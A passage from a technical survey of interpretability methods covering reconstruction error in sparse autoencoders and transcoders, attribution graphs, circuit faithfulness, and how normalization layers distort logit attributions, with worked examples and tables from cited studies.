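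Makelov and colleagues found a related problem in dictionaries of activations. In GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task, the vector that determines where one attention head attends contains information about both names. Removing the information about either name changed the final logit difference by about 0.5, so the two names mattered about equally to the answer. Yet across a wide range of training settings, autoencoders trained on this vector learned clear features for the indirect object's names but few for the subject's names. The part of the vector for the indirect object was slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened it, the autoencoders learned more features for the subject.

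Squared error gives more weight to the longer part regardless of its effect on the answer, so Makelov and colleagues judged each reconstruction by substituting it into the model and measuring how much of the original logit difference remained. Their hand-built dictionary preserved the difference well. Autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts preserved clearly less of it, and those trained on general web text preserved even less.

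### Massive activations

Variance explained is especially misleading when one direction contains most of the variance. In many models, a few coordinates of the hidden state take enormous values at a few positions, often at the first token. These are called massive activations. Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction, and let u_1 and u_rest be the unexplained shares of the variance along that direction and outside it. The total unexplained share is

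u_total = w · u_1 + (1 − w) · u_rest

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly. The first term is then negligible, and the total understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). The study trained TopK autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models, including these four:

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total variance explained | Remaining variance left unexplained |
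|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

Gemma-2-9B has the worst dictionary of the four by total variance explained, but outside the dominant direction its dictionary leaves less unexplained than those for Qwen and Llama. Only the last column is relevant to the residual for an output direction perpendicular to the dominant one.

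The study's remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained share of the variance outside that component from 33.0% to 21.8%. When the reconstruction replaced the real state, the increase in the model's average loss also fell, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats per token. Total variance explained rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%, so someone comparing the two dictionaries by that figure would have seen almost no difference.

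Published dictionaries vary widely in the ratio of the unexplained share outside the dominant direction to the total unexplained share. For Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, this ratio was typically 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths were left out. The ratio also depends on how the activations are scaled. For one OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2, it was 10.9 when the study measured error in the original activations and 1.03 when it first normalized each activation, as OpenAI had done in training. A figure for variance explained is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which positions it includes and how the activations were scaled.

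A dictionary on the final residual stream may largely avoid this problem. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction held 93–94% of the variance in an early and a middle layer, but only 11% in the last layer. At 11%, the formula gives a discrepancy of about 12%. This result is for one model, so the share is worth measuring in another model before assuming it is low there too.

### Cutting the list short

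Hardly anyone publishes all the contributions to a score. If T is the sum of the contributions that a list omits, the score is

s = c_0 + (sum of listed c_i) + T + r

To the reader of the list, T is a second residual. It can easily be larger than the first. He and colleagues list six features for the difference between "summarize" and "delete", and the rest of the sum follows by subtraction:

| Part of the score | Logits |
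|---|---|
| Base term | 0 |
| Six listed features | −3.42 |
| All other features | −0.70 |
| Residual term | +0.12 |
| Exact score | −4.00 |

Using all of its features, this dictionary reconstructs the score to within 3%, but the six features alone leave an error of 15%. The omitted features contribute nearly six times as much as the residual.

Even a long list of features can misstate the score. Across the six models, the median number of features needed to reach 80% of the total absolute contribution ranges from 65 to 107. The remaining 20% can be larger than the score, because positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, if the positive contributions add up to 11 and the negative ones to −9, the score is 2 and the total absolute contribution is 20. A list with 80% of that total omits terms whose absolute values add up to 4 logits. If these were all negative, the listed features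 would add up to 6, three times the actual score. If they were all positive, the listed features would add up to −2 and favour the wrong token.

A cut-off does the most damage when it separates features that cancel each other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured this cancellation in the groups of features that help rebuild the dominant direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of these features' separate contributions outside that direction added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. The ratio was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and just under 1 for random groups of features. A list that includes only one of two cancelling features can have a large T even if r is close to zero.

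The number of terms also matters when comparing residuals between methods. Any complete set of n perpendicular directions rebuilds every vector exactly, so r = 0, but it spreads the score over as many as n terms. Results from He and colleagues for principal components on Qwen3.5-2B show this trade-off. Going from 256 to 1,024 components raised coverage from 27% to 54%, but it also raised the number of components needed for 80% of the absolute contribution from 78 to 337. Their sparse dictionary reaches about 78% coverage with roughly as many terms as the 256-component version.

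### What to report beside a feature list

Every published list of features should include a breakdown like the one for "summarize" and "delete". The breakdown should also give the number of omitted features and their total absolute contribution, since −0.70 could be the sum of a few small terms or of many large ones that cancel. The probabilities of the two tokens are also useful, because they show whether either token was likely.

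One prompt can also have a small residual by luck, so readers need the typical and the largest |r| for the same kind of comparison on the same model, with near ties shown separately. To judge an explanation of why the top token beat the runner-up, for example, they need residuals from other runner-up comparisons, not from comparisons with the vocabulary average.

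## Errors at every layer and what they contain

A dictionary on the final state can identify the features present there, but not how the network computed them. To trace a score further back, researchers fit dictionaries to many layers at once. Each layer then has its own reconstruction error, and later layers take those errors as input along with everything else in the residual stream.

### One residual term per layer

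The final state is the sum of the embedding x_0, the attention outputs a_l and the MLP outputs m_l. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds each MLP output:

m_l = b_l + Σ_i z_{l,i} d_{l,i} + e_l

Substituting this into the score gives

s = c_0 + (q · x_0)/σ + Σ_l (q · a_l)/σ + Σ_l Σ_i z_{l,i} (q · d_{l,i})/σ + Σ_l (q · e_l)/σ

The offsets b_l go into the base term c_0. The last sum is the residual term r, which now has one part for each layer. If seventeen layers each contribute an error of 0.1 logits, the errors add up to 1.7 logits if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.4 if the signs are random.

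This sum covers only the direct route from each layer to the logits. An error in layer 3 also changes layer 4's input, so it can help activate a feature there. That feature's contribution will then look fully explained.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced these indirect routes in an 18-layer research model and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built attribution graphs by applying the identity repeatedly, first to a logit, then to the features that feed it, then to the features that feed those.

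The main obstacle is the nonlinearity of the MLPs, so the method replaces their computation with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

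Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same top token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Each layer's error changes the input to the next transcoder, which then makes a further error on an input unlike its training data.

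To remove this discrepancy for a single prompt, the researchers add each recorded error back as a constant vector and hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The activations and logits of the resulting "local replacement model" match the original's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper that uses the same construction, points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors were recorded on that input.

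With everything else fixed, the only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds that decide whether a feature is active. Any vector written to the stream reaches the final state through fixed linear steps, either by staying in the stream or by passing through attention heads. Let g be the direction we get by carrying q/σ back through those steps to a given layer and position. The score is then

s = c_0 + Σ g · x_0 + Σ z_i (g · d_i) + Σ g · e

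where the sums run over all layers and positions, and each term uses the g for its own place in the network. For a cross-layer feature, we add up g · d_i over all the layers it writes to. The attention outputs no longer appear, because the formula credits what they copied to whatever wrote it.

Each term is an edge in the graph from a token embedding, a feature or an error node to the score. The edges add up to the score because every step is linear. Replacing q with a feature's encoder weights u_i also splits that feature's value before its threshold into edges, as in direct feature attribution.

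In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" feed features that promote an initial D, which feed features that promote "DAG". The words "Analytics" and "Group" have similar paths. Each group of features also has direct edges to the "DAG" logit.

Holding the attention patterns fixed can remove the interesting part of an explanation. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attends to that token, which is presumably because "Aunt" came before it.

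### The replacement and completeness scores

The following small graph has one text position, no attention and no base term. Feature 1 is in the first layer and feature 2 in the second. Each column splits one target into its incoming edges.

| From | Into feature 1 | Into feature 2 | Into the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | – | – | 6 |
| Error, layer 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
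| Error, layer 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The residual term r is 2, or 20% of the score. It doesn't include the error in layer 1, even though that error supplies a quarter of the input to feature 2, which contributes most of the score.

To include such indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into the same target. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other node, over paths of any length, is

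B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, feature 2 has an influence of 0.6 on the score. Feature 1 has an influence of 0.1 directly and 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 through feature 2, for a total of 0.4. The embedding's influence is 0.65, the layer-1 error's is 0.15 and the layer-2 error's is 0.2. These last three add up to 1 because every path starts at an embedding or an error.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the embeddings, here 0.65. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from embeddings and features, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the example, these shares are 0.8 for the output, 0.75 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 1, with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Completeness is therefore 1.65/2, or about 0.83.

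Neither score can be determined from the residual term r. If two error nodes contribute +2 and −2 directly to a logit, they leave r at zero, but both scores count them in full because they use absolute values.

The replacement score falls as paths get longer. If errors supply a tenth of the input at every step, the share of influence that traces back to the embeddings is 0.9 after one step and 0.66 after four.

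### Published scores

These values show the same effect in real models:

| Model and prompts | Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt ending in "telephone" | Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Same model and prompt | Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues, and the third from *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. One of its GPT-2 graphs, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The table can't show that the library's transcoders are better than Anthropic's, because the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ.

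The first two rows are a fairer comparison because their completeness is nearly the same, yet the per-layer graph has a much lower replacement score. Its longer paths may explain the difference. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from embedding to logit had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If we treat completeness as the share explained at each step, 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40, close to the published replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt than the scores.

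Shorter paths can leave out intermediate steps in the model's computation, though. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven steps that all involve Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph collapses them into features in layer 1. If the original model does build up the signal over several layers, the cross-layer graph omits those steps.

Pruning leaves more of the score unexplained. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers usually show only its most influential parts. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors when they evaluate a pruned graph. On another acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that their default setting keeps, and 0.58 with 27.

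The same names can also refer to different quantities. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, gives both scores for the part of a graph a user has selected. These versions credit only features that the user has put into groups, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains. A low value may mean that the user left many features ungrouped, even if the transcoder has small errors.

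Another way to shrink the graph is to change what the dictionary reconstructs. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained autoencoders on the average state over each turn of a conversation with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They estimate that a 250-token conversation with ten turns would need about 5,000 candidate nodes over four layers instead of 128,000. The squared error was 9.7% of the squared length for turn averages, but 180% when they applied the same autoencoder to individual tokens. A logit depends on the state at a single position, so a small error on turn averages is little evidence of how well these features would explain one token's score. The edges are also first-order estimates, so their sum may not be exact.

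### Causes that the graph leaves out

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues say that they "pop out of nowhere". In the network, of course, they have causes. An error is the difference between what the MLP wrote and what the transcoder predicted, and both depend on the layer's input. In the small graph, feature 1 may have caused part of the layer-2 error by changing the MLP's input in a way that the transcoder failed to follow. The graph gives feature 1 no credit for that part of the score, so its influence of 0.4 leaves out a route of unknown size and sign. (The error can also change when someone removes a feature, which matters for the tests in a later section.)

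Sometimes the errors contain most of the information needed to explain the model's behaviour. One of the paper's prompts asks for a macro that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and randomly capitalised. The model refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features to anything in the request. They suggest that the prompt is too unlike the transcoder's training data, so the method may be least informative on the kind of unusual input that safety researchers want to understand.

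The errors are also sizable on ordinary text. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 30 million features, had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

### Circuits with and without error nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on the errors. They used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The task was subject-verb agreement, for example choosing between "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms, which equals their logit difference.

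For each node, whether feature or error, they estimated how much the measure would change if the node took its value from a second prompt with the other grammatical number. The nodes with the largest estimated effects form the circuit C. They then set every node outside the circuit to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average measure, M the full model and ∅ a model with all nodes set to their averages. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit 0.5 and the chosen circuit 2, faithfulness is 0.6. The evaluation left the first third of the network intact, because the features there respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

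About 100 feature and error nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. With single neurons as nodes, explaining half took about 1,500 for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. This comparison somewhat favors the feature circuits, since an error node is a whole vector and can contain any number of things. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries did moderate damage. Removing the errors of the residual-stream dictionaries severely disrupted both models and limited the performance that a circuit of any size could reach.

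The position of the dictionaries helps explain the difference. Omitting an MLP dictionary's error affects only one of the many outputs that add up to the residual stream, but a residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct everything the network has computed so far. If the reconstruction at each layer kept 90% of a signal, and no later layer restored the loss, only 12% would remain after 20 layers.

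The errors alone were not sufficient for the task. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the models' performance, even with all error nodes left in place. But the features could not fully support the task without the residual-stream errors. We can't tell from this experiment whether the errors contain information about grammatical number, because later layers may work badly when the usual errors are missing, whatever those errors contain.

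### Predictable and unpredictable error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark analysed the error vectors of published autoencoders for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 247,000 token activations from ordinary text, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct.

Their main test asks how much of the error a linear function of the original activation x can predict. A regression finds the matrix M for which Mx comes closest to the error, and the rest is the nonlinear error n:

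e = Mx + n

Since the residual term is a dot product with e, it splits in the same way. For a dictionary on the final state, this gives

r = (q · Mh)/σ + (q · n)/σ

An undiscovered feature would produce an error that can be predicted linearly from the activation x. Suppose x contains w units of a direction y that the dictionary lacks, and y is perpendicular to everything else. The error then contains w·y, which is exactly the projection of x onto y. Projection is linear, so the regression can recover it. An encoder mistake, such as leaving a feature off because its value fell just below the threshold, depends on x in a way that no single matrix reproduces well.

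The regression typically explained about half of the variance in the error vectors, but the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. It was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features. A second regression predicted only the squared length of the error and explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

The second regression's success is also consistent with a sum of undiscovered features. Suppose x is a sum of perpendicular unit directions y_i, each either absent or present with a fixed strength s_i. The dot product of x with Σ s_i y_i is then the sum of s_i² over the features present, which equals the squared length of x. Real features vary in strength and are not quite perpendicular, so the prediction should be good but imperfect.

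The regression does more than correct reconstructions that are too short. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the regression corrected only their length, the predicted error would be parallel to x. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5.

### What happens in larger dictionaries

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as dictionary size grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features fixed. Nearly all the reduction in total error came from the linearly predictable part. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare. Allowing more active features also reduced the nonlinear error.

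When Engels and colleagues extrapolate these trends, their fitted curve for the total error levels off above the constant nonlinear share, so some linearly predictable error would remain even with an enormous dictionary. Larger dictionaries also tended to make large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The paper models the error as a sum of three parts: features that the dictionary has not learned, dense structure that no small set of directions can represent, and faults that the dictionary introduces itself. These lead to different predictions:

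| Content of the error | In a larger dictionary | What else should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered features | Keeps shrinking as the dictionary learns them | A second dictionary trained on the errors |
| Dense or nonlinear structure | Levels off | More active features, or a separate dense component |
| Faults of the dictionary | Can persist at any size | A better encoder or training method |

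The levelling off suggests that undiscovered features aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. Engels and colleagues think the linearly predictable part of the error consists mostly of undiscovered features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced faults.

To check this, they built artificial data for which they knew the answer. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as the true activations and hid some of its features. They then added noise to the activations to represent dense structure, and to the second reconstruction to represent introduced faults. Their estimates of the two parts correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amount of matching noise, and at most 0.14 with the amount of the other kind. But the method failed when they built the data from random directions, so it relies on real activations resembling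 the data built from reconstructions.

A new autoencoder trained on the linear part of one dictionary's error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Features from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear part were mainly a sparse sum of undiscovered features, a new dictionary would probably explain more than 46% of its variance.

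Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the coefficients, while keeping the learned directions, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left its nonlinear part almost unchanged. So if the nonlinear part consists of faults, they probably come from the directions or from the limit on active features. Both parts of the error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part can't be dismissed as harmless noise.

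The 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, discussed earlier, also bears on these readings. The unstable features it found in GPT-2 covered much the same subspace in every run. One might expect this if activations fill the subspace densely and have no preferred axes, although the study examined what dictionaries capture, not what they miss.

The study of massive activations gives clearer evidence of faults in the dictionary. In Qwen-2.5-7B, subtracting the dominant direction before training the dictionary removed about a third of the error outside that direction, so that third came from how the dictionary was trained. The remaining two thirds could still be any of the three.

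## Removing a feature from the final state

In the two-dimensional example, feature 1 contributes 0.8 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.55. The difference comes from the normalization denominator, which the model recomputes from the changed state, and not from later layers, since none follow the final state. If removing a feature means deleting its whole direction, overlap between directions also changes the result.

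### Recomputing the denominator

The state is h = (7, 1), the output direction is q = (1, −2) and the normalization denominator is σ = 5. Subtracting feature 1's part, (4, 0), leaves (3, 1), whose dot product with q is 1. With the old denominator, the score would be 0.2, which is 0.8 below the original score of 1. But the normalization layer computes a new denominator for the shorter state, σ′ = √((9 + 1)/2) ≈ 2.24, so the score is 0.447 and the drop is 0.553.

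Leaving out constants from biases, removing a part with contribution c changes the score from s to (s − c)σ/σ′. The drop is therefore

drop = c − (s − c)(σ/σ′ − 1)

The last term is the rescaling of everything that remains. For feature 1 it is 0.2 · 1.24 ≈ 0.25.

This term can cancel a contribution completely. For example, the part (3.5, 0.5) is half of h and contributes 0.5 to the score. Removing it doesn't change the score, because the normalization layer scales the other half back up to the same vector. A part at a right angle to q contributes nothing, but removing it changes the score if doing so changes σ.

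Both denominators are positive, so the score after the removal has the same sign as s − c. The contributions therefore correctly predict whether removing a feature would put B ahead of A, though not by how much. A constant from biases can make this prediction wrong, because the normalization layer doesn't rescale the constant.

### The gradient through the normalization

Many attribution methods use the gradient of the score, which describes its response to very small changes in h. With n coordinates and ε ignored, σ = ‖h‖/√n, and the derivative of σ with respect to h is h/(nσ). The quotient rule gives

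∇s = q/σ − (q · h) h / (nσ³)

and since nσ² = ‖h‖²,

∇s = [q − (q · h/‖h‖²) h] / σ

The square brackets contain q without its component along h. In the example the gradient is (0.06, −0.42), and its dot product with feature 1's part, (4, 0), is 0.24. This product is known as gradient times activation. For any part x_k of the state with contribution c_k, it equals

∇s · x_k = c_k − s (h · x_k)/‖h‖²

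The fractions (h · x_k)/‖h‖² add up to 1 over all parts, so the terms add up to s − s = 0:

| Part of h | Contribution | Drop when removed | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset b | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Feature 2 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| Error e | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0 |

In any RMSNorm model with no biases after the normalization, doubling h leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient has no component along h. But the dot product q · h depends only on the component of q along h, which is missing from the gradient. Expressing gradient terms as percentages of the score is therefore meaningless.

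The three columns answer different questions:

- The contribution of 0.8 is feature 1's share of the score that the model computed, at the scale the model used.
- The drop of 0.55 is the effect of removing the feature and running the output layers again.
- The gradient term of 0.24 describes a small change. Strengthening the feature by 1% would raise the score by about 0.0024.

The drops add up to 0.21, which has no particular meaning, because each removal starts again from the complete state.

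*Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the same formula for LayerNorm, with the centred state in place of h. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result about sums with ε included. For a LayerNorm without its gain and bias, the gradient-times-activation terms for the input add up to only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total for the output. With a variance of 4 and ε = 0.00001, that fraction is about 2.5 millionths.

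They fix this by treating the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient, which takes one extra call in common software. The gradient is then q/σ, and gradient times activation is exactly the contribution c_k. Without the extra call, gradient times activation gives the right-hand column of the table instead. They also treat attention weights as constants. In tests that removed or added inputs in order of relevance, the corrected method did better than existing ones on most tasks.

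### Integrating through the normalization

The gradient changes as a feature shrinks. Halving feature 1 lowers the score by 0.17, and removing the other half lowers it by another 0.39. Averaging the gradient over the whole removal and multiplying by the part removed gives the exact total drop, 0.55. Two methods from 2026 apply this idea to the steps that build up a network's final state.

An earlier section supposed that the stream in the example was (4, 3) before the later layers added (3, −2). With its own denominator of 3.54, the earlier state has a score of −0.57. The later layers therefore raised the score by 1.57. Here is what each method credits to them:

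| Method | Credit to the later layers |
|---|---|
| Denominator fixed at 5 | 1.40 |
| Gradient at the final state | 1.02 |
| Gradient averaged along the step | 1.57 |

*IG-Lens* (by Nguyen, 2026, not the Nguyễn of *Logit Prisms*) uses such averages to divide a probability among layers. Contributions in logits can't be converted directly into probabilities, because the effect of a change in logits depends on the starting value. With two tokens, A and B, raising A's logit minus B's from −0.57 to 1 raises the probability of A from 36% to 73%. The same increase starting from 4 raises it by only 1.4 percentage points.

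IG-Lens therefore puts the softmax inside the calculation. It starts from a baseline state, the average over the positions in the text, and moves in straight lines through the states after selected layers up to the final one. Let f(h) be the probability that the output layers assign to the chosen token for state h. Integrating the gradient of f along a line gives the difference between the values of f at its two ends, so layer l gets

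f(h_l) − f(h_{l−1})

where h_{l−1} is the state after the previous selected layer. Intermediate terms cancel in the sum, and the total is exactly the final probability minus the baseline probability. In effect, each layer's credit is the change in the logit lens's probability since the previous selected layer, and no gradient needs to be computed at all.

For example, when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, the last layer supplies 0.59 of the probability of the final fragment, "anoi". For the word "capital", layer 12 brings the probability close to 1, and layer 14 then lowers it by 0.08.

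The sum is exact, but a layer's credit depends on which other layers the researcher selects, because it covers every change since the previous selected layer. The credit also depends on the output layers giving sensible predictions from early states, which the logit lens often failed to do in GPT-2. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores a layer's effects through later layers, and proposes a removal experiment to test it but reports no results.

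IG-Lens scores each layer as a whole. To find how much each part of a layer's step contributes, one needs the averaged gradient itself as a direction. In the toy example, this gradient is (0.195, −0.490), compared with q/σ = (0.2, −0.4). The dot product of this gradient with each part of a step is that part's contribution, and the contributions add up to the exact change.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use this direction for VideoMamba, a video classifier built as a state-space model, which processes a sequence by updating a running state instead of using attention. The residual stream passes through an RMSNorm without bias before reaching the classifier, so the formulas above apply. They find that the component of the output direction along the final state, which the gradient leaves out, is 32–44% as long as the output direction.

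*Observable Propagation* suggests that the projection hardly changes the gradient's length. The two findings are compatible, because removing a component 44% as long as the gradient leaves a vector 90% as long as the original. Removing it can still change the attribution considerably, because every part of the state that lies along h no longer receives credit.

A single gradient at the final state is a poor approximation for VideoMamba because the median block changes the stream by 24% of its length, and the first block by 97%. With the averaged gradients, the blocks' contributions matched the change in the logit to within rounding. Contributions computed from the gradient at the final state added up to only 24–35% of the sum with a fixed denominator. They would add up to zero over a complete set of parts, but this sum presumably leaves out the embedding from which the stream starts.

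Trędowicz and colleagues also tested whether the choice of direction gives better explanations. They restored or deleted regions of a video in order of attribution and recorded how the prediction responded. On this measure, where higher is better, the results for ranking regions across all frames were:

| Output direction | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.373 | 0.414 |
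| Gradient at the final state | 0.384 | 0.439 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.390 | 0.452 |

The averaged gradient did best on both datasets, each with 2,000 clips, but the gains were modest. For ranking whole frames on Something-Something v2, the plain classifier weights did about as well. The test also runs the whole network on the edited video, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the final normalization.

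Trędowicz and colleagues argue that a part that only rescales the stream should get no credit, because it doesn't affect the logit. That is right if credit means the effect of removing the part, but the half of h in the earlier example does supply half of the dot product, which matters if credit means a share of the model's score. The averaged gradient also depends on the order of the steps, and it equals the effect of removing a step and recomputing σ only for the last step.

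### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Another way to avoid the problem is to remove the normalization from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They made LayerNorm linear by replacing σ with a constant, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they removed one normalization at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total. An extra term in the training loss kept σ similar across positions. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies for just as long with LayerNorm in place.

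The average losses on text from a dataset called the Pile were as follows. Baroni and colleagues had left out passages with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

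The loss rises by 0.03 to 0.10 over the original. For GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the increase also occurs in the control, so the fine-tuning text probably causes most of it. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap between the models with and without LayerNorm.

Removing LayerNorm causes more problems on rare inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a median loss close to the original model's but an average loss of 130, because it is extremely overconfident on a few passages. The paper's original title and abstract also claimed more than these experiments support. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

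Baroni and colleagues measured how much holding the denominator σ fixed matters in practice. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect, which they got by subtracting the head's output from the final state and recomputing σ. They used the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 passages. The average absolute difference between the two measures was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval of 30–66%. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. For the four parts of the toy example, it is 40%.

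The 49% may not apply to logit differences, because Baroni and colleagues measured single logits. The rescaling term in the formula for the drop is proportional to the score that remains, and a single logit includes any amount shared by all tokens, which cancels in a difference. Repeating the measurement for differences would be useful, because most attributions explain differences.

The contributions that direct logit attribution computes still add up to the logit. They are wrong by about half only when used to predict what removing a head would do.

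Whether the denominator is recomputed or held fixed also matters at earlier normalizations, where a removal also changes what later layers compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting four coordinates at the attention inputs of a small model cut its average task score from 29% to 4%, but only to 15% when the denominators were held fixed.

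Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. On 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type, its errors were about as large in GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm as in the control. The network's other nonlinearities are probably the main source of these errors.

The new models are also more confident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. One reason may be the loss of confidence neurons. These neurons in the last MLP add nearly the same amount to every logit, so they contribute almost nothing directly to logit differences. But they change the length of the final state and hence σ, which scales all logit differences. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original GPT-2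 Medium but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was also much smaller in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone weakened these neurons.

Confidence neurons would be missing from any list of the largest contributions to a logit difference, no matter how small the residual is. They are also an example of how a model without LayerNorm can work differently from the original. Attributions for such a model are exact, but they describe a different model, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using it as a stand-in for the original.

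### When directions overlap

So far, removing a feature has meant subtracting its term z_i d_i from the state. Researchers often delete the direction instead, so that the state has no component along d_i. This also removes any component along d_i that comes from the other features, the offset and the error.

In the example, feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the coefficient 2.5, but the component of h along that direction is 5. Feature 1 supplies 2.4 of this, the offset 0.6 and the error −0.5. Deleting the direction therefore removes twice as much as subtracting the feature's own term:

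| Drop in the score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the term, σ fixed | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Subtract the term, σ recomputed | 0.55 | −0.90 |
| Delete the direction, σ fixed | 1.40 | −1.00 |
| Delete the direction, σ recomputed | 3.83 | −1.83 |

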